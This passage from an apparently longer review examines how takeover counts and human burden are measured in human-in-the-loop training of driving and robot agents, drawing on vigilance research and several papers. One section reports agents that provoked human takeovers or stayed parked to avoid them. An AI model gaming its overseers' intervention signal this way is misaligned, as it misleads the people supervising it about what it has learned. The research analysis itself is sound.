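| 2 s | 13 | 41.6% | 27 s | 50 s |
| 3 s | 10 | 48.1% | 31 s | 49 s |

From the first row to the last, the number of takeovers falls by 78% while the time under human control more than triples. The model and the video are the same in every row. The shortest takeovers require the least total time from the person when switching is very fast, but the most when each switch takes one second. In that case, the person would need 100 seconds to supervise one minute of driving, so the robot would have to wait. The shortest and longest settings require the same amount of the person's time when a switch takes about 0.28 seconds.

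The count in the first row is probably too high. With one-step takeovers, the analysis counts every step that needs help as a separate takeover. If the robot needs help for three steps in a row, a real person would take over once and keep control for all three. Part of the fall from 45 to 18 therefore comes from merging steps that a person would have handled in one takeover anyway. The recorded video also stays the same whatever the person does, so the analysis can't show whether a longer takeover would have solved the robot's problem.

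Results in *AURA* show why it matters which of these figures a paper presents. The system lets people guide a robot with written instructions or sketches instead of steering it, and the abstract reports that this reduces the frequency of takeovers by more than 44%. That figure matches the results for written instructions with two-second takeovers, where the "operation frequency" fell from 1.122 to 0.624. But the operation frequency is the number of human-controlled steps per second, which is the takeover rate in different units. The number of takeovers rose from about 7 to 10 per minute. Written instructions reduced the share of time under human control from 22.4% to 12.5%, but if each switch takes longer than about 0.9 seconds, the additional switches take more time than the instructions save.

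## Watching time and mental workload

Both burden formulas leave out the time a person spends watching before taking control. Under human-gated supervision, attended time always equals the length of the run. As the agent improves, the person spends less of that time in control and more watching.

### In control for 6% of the steps

When Peng and colleagues trained an agent in Grand Theft Auto V, the supervisor controlled only 1,200 of the 20,000 steps, or 6%, but watched for the rest of the 16-minute experiment. If the agent had needed half as much help, the supervisor would have spent 600 more steps watching instead of driving.

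Li and colleagues present the falling takeover rate of their method HACO as a fall in "human cognitive cost". They worry that frequent requests for help could exhaust the expert, who would then give late or incorrect feedback. But the takeover rate measures only how much the expert drives, so it can serve as a measure of mental effort only if watching takes little effort.

Both studies required long rests, which suggests that the researchers expected whole sessions to be tiring. HACO's participants rested for at least three hours after each session of nearly an hour. Peng and colleagues set the same minimum rest and limited each experiment to one hour, though a run of 40,000 steps would take slightly longer than that at 10 steps a second. With one-hour sessions and three-hour rests, a person can complete two sessions in an eight-hour day. They can do other things while they rest, but the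 rests mean that the laboratory needs more supervisors or more days. The three-hour minimum was a precaution, since neither study tested how long people need to recover.

Peng and colleagues also list an assumption among their method's limitations: that the human is available and attentive throughout training. An appendix shows how much depends on this. It gives an upper limit on the expected number of unwanted actions during training, with later ones counting for less:

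unwanted actions ≤ (κ + ε · ψ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ψ is the takeover rate, ε is the chance that the human's own action is bad, and γ is the discount factor. The remaining term, κ, is the chance that the agent proposes an unwanted action at a given step and the human lets it through. As takeovers become rare, ε · ψ approaches zero, and the limit depends almost entirely on κ.

Suppose an agent proposes an unwanted action in 1% of steps and the supervisor misses 10% of these, so κ is 0.1%. Later the agent proposes unwanted actions half as often, but the supervisor is now bored and misses 30% of them. κ rises to 0.15%, so 50% more unwanted actions get through.

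### Attention over a long watch

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the observers had to report each double jump. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the next three.

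About one movement in 150 was a double jump, close to the proportion of dangerous actions in the Pong experiment (one in 166). Mackworth's task was harder, though, because his observers had only a moment to notice a small irregularity, while the Pong overseers had slowed the game down and could check each frame.

Rare events are also easier to miss, even without a long watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects, as a baggage screener might. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

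*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people who have to keep watch report a high workload and feel more distressed and less engaged afterwards. An observer who goes ten minutes without intervening may therefore still be working hard.

These findings apply best to the late stages of training. Early on, a supervisor who controls a third or half of all steps is unlikely to lose focus for lack of events. An agent that needs help once every ten minutes creates conditions much more like Mackworth's. The supervisor of a simulated car also has more to look at than a blank dial, which may help or only add distractions. The laboratory percentages therefore cannot be applied directly to a training run, but they are a reason to doubt that a supervisor's attention stays constant as takeovers become less frequent.

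### Eyes on the road

Drivers who supervise automated cars have a similar job, although most are not training the system. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, separates four things that a single measure of attention can confuse: where drivers look, whether they understand what is happening, whether they intend to step in and whether they could handle the car. These develop at different speeds. In her example, a car approaching roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood what is happening or may only be complying with the request.

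Attended time has the same weakness. A clock can record that a supervisor sat in front of the screen for 50 minutes, but not how much of that time they could have prevented a crash.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, studied the first seconds after a driver takes over. They note that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, the usual signs of readiness, only weakly predict a safe takeover. Their model of the driver includes three human limits:

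- Drivers misjudge distances, and the error grows with distance up to a maximum.
- They react especially strongly to objects that approach quickly.
- Some time passes between a decision and the movement of the wheel or pedals.

The software continually adjusts the strength of these limits to match the driver's actions. In a study with 41 people, the adaptive model predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. Its estimates also correlated with measurements of the drivers' eyes. This supports the idea that readiness changes from moment to moment, though the study covers the seconds after a takeover, not the decline of attention over an hour.

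Supervisor A's takeovers in the 10,000-step log lasted 2.5 seconds each, so each fell entirely within those first seconds. A had been watching and was probably better prepared than a driver who had just looked up from a film. Under robot-gated supervision, the person may be doing something else when a request for help arrives, so every takeover could begin with such a period of poor control.

Drivers' own impressions don't settle the question either. Feng cites research in which people rated the information they received before a takeover more highly without necessarily understanding the situation better. Questionnaires can measure how supervision feels, which logs don't record, but they can't establish how well the person supervised.

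### A stress score for four methods

Peng and colleagues gave their five supervisors, students aged 20 to 30, a questionnaire about four of the methods from the driving experiments. The order of methods, tasks and control devices was random for each person, so that practice would not favour one method. For every method they tried, participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Compliance:** Does the agent do what you intend?
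- **Performance:** Does it learn fast and solve the task well?
- **Stress:** Is it tiring or stressful to train this agent?

Higher scores are better for all three, so a lower stress score means more stress. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | PVP | IWR | HG-DAgger | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 4.8 (0.5) | 4.0 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.2) |
| Performance | 4.8 (0.5) | 3.7 (0.9) | 2.2 (1.0) | 3.3 (0.9) |
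| Stress (lower = more stress) | 4.7 (0.6) | 4.5 (0.5) | 3.2 (0.9) | 2.3 (0.9) |

HACO was the most stressful method to supervise, although by the published totals it needed only about half as many human steps as IWR. In this comparison, the number of human steps was not a good measure of strain.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because IWR's total probably includes 30,000 steps of driving recorded before supervision began. Without those steps, the estimated takeover rates are 37% for PVP, 39% for IWR, 43% for HG-DAgger and 48% for HACO, which matches the order of the stress scores. On this reading, the takeover rate ranks the methods correctly but greatly understates the differences in stress. HACO's takeover rate is nine percentage points above IWR's, while its stress score is about half of IWR's.

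The results from CARLA, the second driving simulator, suggest the opposite. HACO needed the fewest human steps, while PVP and HG-DAgger needed almost the same number but received very different stress scores. However, the questionnaire results are not broken down by simulator, so a score can't be matched to the run that caused it.

Peng and colleagues attribute the stress to how the agents moved. Jittery driving is annoying to watch, and sudden, unexpected actions force the supervisor to react at once. HACO's agent picks its actions partly at random to explore, while PVP's agent always takes the action it currently estimates to be best. The researchers chose this design after participants complained that random variation made the agent exhausting to monitor and correct.

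They also tested a version of PVP with random variation in CARLA. Participants reported that the agent often swerved from side to side and was hard to catch when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. The number of human-controlled steps rose from 6,600 to 12,300, and test success fell from 73% to 20%. In this case, the jitter was reflected in the number of human steps as well as in the complaints. But removing the randomness from HACO did not improve its driving, so HACO must have had other problems too.

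An agent that performs worse can be less stressful to supervise. HG-DAgger received the lowest score for performance but was less stressful than HACO. Participants read in the questionnaire that an agent can perform badly without tiring them, or perform well and still tire them with unexpected behaviour.

This wording may have influenced the answers. The stress question lists swerving, unexpected behaviour and the need to re-teach the agent as possible sources of tiredness, so participants learned which causes the researchers had in mind. Because the scale was reversed, someone who wanted to report high stress could also have chosen 5 by mistake.

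It is also unclear how many answers are behind each average. If five people each gave one whole-number rating, the averages would be multiples of 0.2, and 4.7, 4.5 and 2.3 are not. Some participants may have rated a method several times, for different tasks or devices, or not at all. With so few people, the gap of 0.2 between PVP and IWR is not evidence of a real difference. The gap of more than two points between HACO and the other two is harder to dismiss, but it comes from young students who play video games and may not hold for other supervisors.

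### Three robots and a card game

The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* measured workload and performance together. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics or AI, supervised three simulated robots, each placing a ring over a peg. With the three robot-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, until a chime signalled that a robot needed help. They then switched to the robot's screen, helped it and any others that were waiting, and returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game to play, and they watched all three robots and decided when to step in.

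Each session lasted 350 time steps, or 10 to 13 minutes. After trying all four methods in random order, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). These are two of the six ratings in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used workload questionnaire. A high score means more strain, unlike in the PVP study. *ThriftyDAgger* charts the ratings and describes them as similar for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger and much higher for the other two methods.

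| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Idle steps per robot | Tasks completed | Mental demand and frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 38.4 | 3.0 | Higher |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | Not reported | 5.1 | Higher |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 37.1 | 5.1 | Lower |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 25.8 | 9.2 | Lower |

Each takeover involves two context switches, so participants experienced about 44 with SafeDAgger, 21 with HG-DAgger, 20 with LazyDAgger and 16 with ThriftyDAgger. Idle steps, which a robot spends waiting for help, measure the fleet's lost time rather than the person's effort.

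For SafeDAgger, the counts are consistent with the ratings. It required only 7% more human actions than LazyDAgger but more than twice as many takeovers, and participants found it more frustrating. They complained that they made little progress in the card game and that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations. The takeover count reflects the first complaint but not the second, because a repeated request about the same problem counts the same as a request about a new one.

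For HG-DAgger, they disagree. It involved about as many takeovers as LazyDAgger and 10% fewer human actions, yet participants rated it as more demanding and more frustrating. The burden formula from *ThriftyDAgger* would also get this wrong. With L as the time needed to take over and hand back control, the burdens are

HG-DAgger: 198 + 10.6L

LazyDAgger: 219.5 + 10.0L

HG-DAgger has the lower burden unless L, the time taken to switch tasks, exceeds about 36 steps, or roughly a minute in this study. Switching between a card game and a robot should take far less time. The formula does not account for keeping track of three robots at once, which participants found cumbersome.

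HG-DAgger's sessions lasted 793 seconds on average, and participants controlled a robot for 533 of them. Neither count includes the other 260 seconds, although participants had to pay attention throughout. The sessions were longer than the other methods' sessions because the computer needed extra time to draw all three robots, so the difference in session length overstates the difference in supervision.

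This is the best evidence here that watching is itself a burden, because participants using HG-DAgger had one fewer job and still felt more strain. The study cannot show how much strain comes from watching a single robot, which is the usual arrangement in training. Participants also gave all their ratings at the end, so they had to remember how each method had felt. Because the sessions were short, the results reflect the difficulty of monitoring several things at once more than the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth found.

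The card game provides a measure that does not depend on opinions. Subtracting the time participants spent controlling robots from the length of the session leaves the time available for the game:

| Method | Session | Time controlling robots | Time left | Pairs found | Pairs per minute left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 613 s | 448 s | 165 s | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 610 s | 415 s | 194 s | 20.9 | 6.5 |
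| ThriftyDAgger | 626 s | 365 s | 260 s | 33.0 | 7.6 |

Participants found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, mostly because they had 34% more time and partly because they played faster. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but they played at almost the same pace between interruptions, even though the extra interruptions could have made them forget more cards. The interruptions apparently annoyed people without slowing them down much, so a secondary task alone would not have captured the frustration, just as the takeover count alone would not have captured the strain of watching. These rates come from group averages, and differences between individuals could hide a small effect.

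### An agent that learns when to ask

If watching is costly, one solution is to let the person stop. Cai and colleagues designed their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) for this purpose. From the person's takeovers in the first one or two episodes, the software learns a score that predicts whether a human would want to intervene:

- The human's own action in a situation gets a target score of −1, meaning that no help is needed.
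- The agent's action in the same situation gets a target score of +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount.

The software also passes scores back to earlier situations, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the agent's actions become more like the human's, fewer of them receive a score of +1 in training, and the agent asks less often. It asks for help when its score exceeds a threshold, which the software keeps resetting so that about 5% of the situations the agent has handled alone would score above it.

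ThriftyDAgger requests help partly when five versions of the policy disagree. According to Cai and colleagues, measuring disagreement can miss danger and can also trigger unnecessary requests. In one of their driving examples, the car in front suddenly turned right and the disagreement between policies gave no warning. In another, the policies disagreed on a curve that the agent could already handle. On a simple test road, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 steps and not at all after 4,000, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help at both obstacles.

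To measure effort, Cai and colleagues count "expert-involved steps", the steps during which the expert has to monitor the agent. For human-gated methods, these are all the steps of the run. For robot-gated methods, they are the steps on which the expert acts. Each method had a budget of 2,000 such steps in MetaDrive:

| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Expert's actions | All steps | Test success |
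|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |

The abstract claims a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". In this table, the expert acted on only 5% fewer steps with AIM. The 40% matches the difference in test success, so AIM produced a better driver for nearly the same effort. AIM saved much more effort in a second task, where the agent navigates four rooms. It used 400 expert actions and succeeded in 63% of tests, while ThriftyDAgger used 2,000 and succeeded in 42%.

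The comparison between AIM and PVP depends on how much watching counts as effort. PVP's expert acted on 400 steps and would have watched for another 1,600, while AIM's expert acted on 1,900. The two methods are nearly equal in expert-involved steps, a measure that treats watching a step as being as tiring as driving one. If only takeover steps count, AIM needed almost five times as much human effort.

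AIM's advantage also depends on whether the person can use the time between requests. The agent drove alone for about 5,800 steps, or nearly ten minutes at 10 steps a second. Cai and colleagues do not report the number of takeovers. If each lasted 10 steps on average, there would have been 190, with gaps of about three seconds, too short to do anything else. If each lasted 100 steps, the gaps would have averaged 30 seconds, long enough to play a card game but hardly to write a report. A person who had to stay at the wheel throughout would have spent all 7,700 steps supervising, nearly four times as long as with PVP.

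In these experiments, a neural network trained for 20 million steps stood in for the human expert. It succeeded in 84% of test episodes, never got tired, and could take over the moment the agent asked. Cai and colleagues name the lack of a user study as a limitation, so their claim that AIM reduces mental effort is a prediction. The *ThriftyDAgger* study makes it plausible, since participants felt less strain with two of the three robot-gated methods than when they watched the robot, but SafeDAgger shows that a system that asks too often can be just as unpleasant as watching.

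The greatest risk with AIM is that the agent fails to request help when it should, in which case the software carries out the agent's own action. Under human-gated supervision, an attentive person might still notice the danger and take over, but with AIM the person may be looking elsewhere. Some missed requests are likely because the threshold selects the situations with the highest scores and does not define how much danger is acceptable. If the agent is in trouble more often than the threshold allows for, it will not request help in some of those situations.

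Cai and colleagues examine this risk indirectly. They record how often the agent would have acted differently from the expert in situations where the expert brakes or steers hard. This happened less with AIM than with the other two robot-gated methods, and after 5,000 steps AIM was about level with PVP. But the agent may have asked for help in some of these situations, so the measure does not count missed requests. The results include safety violations in tests after training but not crashes during training, when a missed request would cause harm.

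In a simulator, such a crash only ends one episode. Peng and colleagues argue that people training a real self-driving car from inside it would face serious risks if they could act only when the system asked. They therefore prefer to let the human intervene at any time, though they list the constant attention this requires as a limitation. For later work, they suggest involving people only when the agent is uncertain, which would save attention but bring back the risk of a missed request.

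## Why takeovers can fall when the agent has not improved

A takeover count can fall for reasons other than the agent learning, though researchers often treat a fall as evidence of learning. A takeover happens only when the agent does something and a person objects to it, so the count can also fall because the person has changed, or because the agent avoids objections without having learned the task. Several training methods penalise the agent for takeovers, which makes the second of these more likely.

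### How HACO penalises a takeover

HACO, one of the methods from the driving experiments, gives the agent a penalty when a person takes over. Li and colleagues calculate it from the agent's proposed action and the human's action:

penalty = 1 − cosine(agent's action, human's action)

The cosine is 1 if the two actions point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so the penalty, which is 1 minus the cosine, lies between 0 and 2. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, with negative numbers for left and for braking. The agent proposes driving straight and accelerating (0, 0.5), but the human steers left and brakes (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine is −0.8, so the penalty is 1.8. If the agent had proposed the human's manoeuvre at half the strength (−0.3, −0.4), the penalty would have been 0, because the cosine does not depend on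 how strong the actions are.

This formula allows for slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be steering away from the danger. A fixed penalty would punish that correct action, but the cosine penalty is small because the agent and the human now agree.

HACO applies the penalty only on the first step of a takeover. Supervisors A and B in the 10,000-step log each controlled 1,000 steps, but A's agent would have received up to 40 penalties and B's agent up to 10. The penalty therefore tracks the number of interventions more closely than the takeover rate.

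The mistake behind a takeover often happens several steps earlier. HACO therefore estimates future penalties with a separate value function:

Q_int(s, a) = penalty now + γ · Q_int(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action and γ is 0.99. A penalty of 1 expected in 20 steps adds 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, to the estimate for the current action. Training then favours actions with a high value by the human's standards and a low expected penalty.

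### One car heads for the road edge, another stays parked

Li and colleagues checked the design with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system. They trained the normal version three times but ran each ablation only once, with one human supervisor.

| Version | Test return | Safety violations per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
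| No penalty for takeovers | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Constant penalty of 1 | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |

Without a penalty, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. HACO gives high values to human actions, and the learning update spreads those values to the situations that lead to human control. Heading off the road forces the human to take over, so the agent learned to do it. With a supervisor on board, such a car can still reach its destination, but in the unassisted tests it consistently left the road.

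Peng and colleagues met the same problem while developing PVP. In a preliminary experiment, they gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control. They could not give its rejected actions a reward of −1, because the usual learning update requires the state that follows an action, and the agent never carried out the rejected actions. The agent could earn rewards only by behaving badly enough to keep the human in control, and it learned nothing useful however much help it received. PVP avoids this problem by directly setting target values for the human's action and the agent's rejected one, which does not require the next state.

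These two agents caused more takeovers than they needed to. An agent trained with a constant penalty of 1 instead stayed at its starting point during tests. Li and colleagues explain that people sometimes intervene at the wrong moment, so a constant penalty also punishes correct actions and the agent can't learn to drive. Standing still also keeps a car out of most situations that would prompt a takeover.

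A parked car can avoid crashes without any driving skill, so a supervisor who stepped in only to prevent crashes would almost never need to take over. In the HACO ablation results, the parked car had the fewest safety violations in the table, about half as many as the normal agent. The results do not include takeovers, and the count in that run may have been high because people supervising HACO also corrected unproductive behaviour.

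The normal HACO agent has a mild form of this problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to drive slowly and often gives way at intersections, because people usually brake to rescue the car and the agent learns from them. In tests, it reached its destination about as often as SAC, the standard algorithm, but its return, which includes a reward for speed, was lower (349 compared with 387). A slow car gives a supervisor fewer reasons to intervene, so part of the fall in takeovers during HACO's training may be due to caution.

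### Takeovers as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases the agent's reward only on takeovers. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so an agent that never causes a takeover gets the highest possible return, zero.

Luo and colleagues designed RLIF for supervisors who notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. For example, a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has not shown the agent how to drive well. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, whereas an agent trained with RLIF learns to avoid the situation that made braking necessary.

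RLIF does assume that people are more likely to intervene when the agent's action is bad. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor who follows this rule:

- If the supervisor's action is better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, the supervisor intervenes with probability β.
- Otherwise, the supervisor intervenes with probability 1 − β.

They typically set β to 0.95, so even a flawless agent faces a takeover on one in 20 of the steps where it has control, and the count never settles at zero. A separate value function determines which action is better. It represents the supervisor's judgement, which can be much better than the supervisor's skill at the task.

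The supervisor's judgement about when to take over mattered more than its skill at the task. In one test on a simulated two-legged walker, the supervisor itself scored only about 20, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. With well-judged takeovers, RLIF trained an agent that scored 103. The agent's score fell to 34 when Luo and colleagues replaced the value function with a much less accurate one, and to 19 when takeovers came at random.

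A takeover rate can also be unrelated to the agent's skill. Luo and colleagues fixed the random supervisor's rate at 30%, 50% or 85%, depending on the setting, so the agent could not have lowered it by learning to walk.

Whether RLIF trains an agent to drive competently or to stay parked depends on the supervisor's standards for intervening. If the supervisor intervenes only to prevent crashes, a parked car earns 0 on every step, the best possible return. If the supervisor uses the value function to decide when to intervene, it would probably take over from a parked car, because driving on is worth more than standing still.

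### The same agent with two supervisors

The count also depends on how well the supervisor spots danger. Suppose an agent causes 100 hazards in a training run. Supervisor C catches 95 of them and takes over needlessly another 60 times, which makes 155 takeovers. Supervisor D catches 70 and takes over needlessly 10 times, which makes 80. Takeovers are 48% lower with D, but missed hazards rise from 5 to 30.

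The table adds two cases in which the agent also changes. Each supervisor catches the same share of hazards and makes the same number of needless takeovers as before.

| Supervisor and agent | Hazards | Caught | Needless takeovers | All takeovers | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, original agent | 100 | 95 | 60 | 155 | 5 |
| D, original agent | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| C, better agent | 60 | 57 | 60 | 117 | 3 |
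| D, worse agent | 140 | 98 | 10 | 108 | 42 |

If the agent causes 40% fewer hazards, C's count falls by only 25%, because the needless takeovers remain. Replacing supervisor C with D lowers the count by almost twice as much without improving the agent. With that change, takeovers can fall from 155 to 108 even while the agent gets 40% worse.

Reviewing only the takeovers would make D look like the better supervisor, because 88% of D's takeovers of the original agent were necessary, compared with 61% of C's. The review would not reveal the missed hazards, which are in the part of the log where nobody intervened.

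C and D could be the same person at the start and the end of a long session, since attention declines over time.

### What changes a supervisor's decisions

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models late intervention as the result of a supervisor's tolerance for error. The supervisor adds up the agent's recent errors and intervenes when the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent makes an error of size 1 on three steps in a row and then corrects itself. A supervisor with a threshold of 2.5 takes over on the third step, while one with a threshold of 4 never does. A higher threshold delays some takeovers and eliminates others, even though the agent behaves the same way.

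Greater tolerance is not always dangerous. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected number of failures in training, similar to Peng and colleagues' limit on unwanted actions but including the supervisor's tolerance:

failures ≤ (ε + κ + γ · ε² · K′ ÷ (1 − γ)) ÷ (1 − γ)

ε covers the human's own bad actions, and κ covers the agent's bad actions that the human misses. K′ measures the human's tolerance as the size of the range of actions they would allow. If ε and κ are both 0.1%, K′ is 2 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.22. Doubling K′ raises it only to 0.24, but tripling κ raises it to 0.42. The takeover count therefore falls both when a supervisor stops making needless takeovers, which adds little risk, and when a supervisor starts missing hazards, which adds a lot.

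Experience also affects when people step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compares novices with intermediate and experienced users in four scenarios, each with a set point at which the robot fails. The novices intervened significantly earlier, often because of obvious cues such as the robot having stopped near a wall. The other groups waited until closer to the failure point. Expertise had a smaller effect than the scenario, but it can still change the count, because intervening early adds a takeover even when the robot would have recovered by itself.

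The study compared different people, so it does not show that one person becomes more patient during a training run. If that happens, takeovers could fall as the supervisor gains experience, even when the agent has stopped learning.

According to *UniIntervene++*, an earlier robot-learning system called Sirius treats takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot. So fewer takeovers may also mean that the person trusts the robot more, which is an improvement only if the robot deserves that trust.

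People are also not fully consistent from moment to moment. *GAINS* (2026), which presents a learning method for such supervisors, describes intervention signals as often delayed and inconsistent when the robot acts many times a second. The same mistake may lead to a takeover in one episode but not in another.

Researchers can reduce these differences with written instructions, but the instructions then influence the count. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. The team therefore used the same operator for all online training and wrote a procedure for when to intervene:

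- The operator controls the robot completely for the first three to five episodes.
- After a severe deviation, the operator lets the robot explore without help, within safety limits.
- After repeated severe deviations, the operator intervenes early.
- After five failed episodes in a row, the operator performs the whole of the next episode.

This procedure requires the takeover rate to start at 100%. If the operator then controls 30% of the sixth episode, the rate has fallen by 70 percentage points mainly because the initial phase has ended. Later, a severe mistake may at first reduce human control. The paper acknowledges that operators can't follow the procedure exactly, so they still use some personal judgement.

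### When fewer takeovers produce a worse driver

The supervisor's habits also affect what the agent learns. Li and colleagues found that HACO's test success fell from 83% to 39.7%, and its average return from 349 to 220, when the supervisor took over less often but kept control for longer.

A likely explanation is HACO's penalty, which applies only to the first step of a takeover. A supervisor who makes fewer, longer takeovers therefore gives the agent fewer signals about what it did wrong. Someone who takes over less often to save effort could end up with an agent that drives worse.

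The evidence for this is limited because the result for the rarer, longer takeovers comes from a single run. Li and colleagues also don't report how many takeovers or human-controlled steps each style involved, so the difference in effort is unknown.

### How often corrections are better than the robot's own action

If every takeover corrected a mistake, the count would at least measure how many mistakes the supervisor noticed. *Q-OIL* tested whether takeovers correct mistakes, using data from 24 training runs by eight participants. The team trained a separate policy for each task and used its value function to estimate how good each action was.

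By this measure, the human's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

*Q-OIL* also estimates how long the task would take after each human action, compared with the best available action. On average, it would take 3.2 times as long after a correction and 1.9 times as long after an action from a full demonstration. People were therefore less effective when they took over partway through than when they performed the whole task. The robot ended 30.1% of takeovers further from its goal than it started.

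These results depend on the value function, which is only an estimate. *Q-OIL* notes that a task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The value function may underrate a correction that follows a different plan from the trained policy. The participants also used a 3D mouse with limited movements, and a better device might have improved their corrections.

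Even so, a takeover is weak evidence that the robot's last action was wrong. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good, relative to the best action, as its actions at other times. These moments differed from others in the lack of progress described earlier.

This is a problem for RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover. In a later *Q-OIL* experiment, four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, and RLIF learned neither within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. Delayed reactions to a stalled robot may be part of the reason, though HIL-SERL, which has no such penalty, also failed. RLIF did succeed with a human operator when Luo and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, including resets, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 attempts.

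### What simulated supervisors leave out

Luo and colleagues warn that their rule for simulated takeovers may not fully represent human behaviour. *Q-OIL* compares that kind of rule with a progress-based one, in which a takeover is likely if the estimated value of the robot's situation has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps. The comparison used human data that the team had held back:

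| Simulated supervisor | Predicted takeovers that matched a human one | Human takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to a lack of progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress-based supervisor was the most realistic, but over 80% of its predictions were wrong and it missed 39% of human takeovers.

The choice of simulated supervisor also changed which learning method looked best. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers, while HG-DAgger did better with the supervisor that reacted to bad actions. Only the progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking of six methods as the four real people. This is a good result, but it comes from two tasks and covers only the order of the methods, not the amount of human effort.

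Even the progress-based supervisor gives a biased measure of effort, because the team drew the lengths of its simulated takeovers from only the shortest 75% of human takeovers. A takeover rate from such a simulation could be too low even if the timing were perfect.

Simulated supervisors of this kind also don't get tired, gain experience or come to trust the robot. Their rule for intervening stays the same throughout, so apart from chance, a fall in takeovers must come from a change in the agent's behaviour. Researchers who train an agent with a person have to check whether that person's standards stayed the same. Human and simulated supervisors can also differ in how much they take over. In the earlier driving experiments, people took over up to 2.4 times as much as a trained policy did.

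### When fewer takeovers do mean a better agent

The case for the count rests on a simple relation:

takeovers = hazards × share caught + needless takeovers

If the supervisor catches a constant share of hazards and makes a constant number of needless takeovers, the total number of takeovers changes only when the number of hazards does. With supervisor C, a fall from 155 to 117 takeovers means C caught 38 fewer hazards. Since C catches 95% of hazards, the agent must have caused 40 fewer. With an attentive, consistent supervisor and an unchanged task, fewer takeovers mean that the agent needs less correction.

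The count is also useful because researchers can collect it during training without stopping for tests, and because it can reflect preferences that are hard to write into a reward, such as how closely a car should follow the one in front.

Several experiments fit this pattern. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, a robot hand learned to turn a pen, and its success rate rose as the takeover rate fell. HACO's takeover rate also fell during training, and the finished agent drove well without a supervisor. *Q-OIL* trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With the paper's method, training needed 17 takeovers and the robot then completed the task in 50% of tests, while with a comparison method, training needed 36 takeovers and the robot failed every test.

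Three other measures help check whether the conditions hold. Safety violations during training help show whether the supervisor is paying attention, because missed hazards sometimes end in crashes. Task progress, such as the share of the route completed, shows whether the agent is avoiding takeovers by doing little. Performance in unassisted tests shows whether the agent can manage without takeovers.

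Peng and colleagues' ablations show why the unassisted test is essential. In one version of PVP, they switched off the update that spreads values from human-controlled steps to other situations:

| | Normal PVP | Without spreading values |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover steps | 14,600 | 13,500 |
| Safety violations in training | 77 | 70 |
| Test success | 86% | 22% |

The weaker version needed slightly fewer takeover steps and had slightly fewer safety violations, so it looked at least as good during training, and how badly it drove became clear only in the tests. In CARLA, a version that did not balance human and agent data in each training batch used 2,800 takeover steps instead of 6,600, but its test success was 33% instead of 73%. The ablations have no standard deviations and were probably single runs, but differences of 64 and 40 percentage points are hard to attribute to chance.

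Together, the three measures can help to explain a fall in takeovers. The table shows what to expect if only one thing has changed:

| Reason for the fall | Safety violations in training | Task progress | Unassisted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has improved | Stay low or fall | Rises | Rises |
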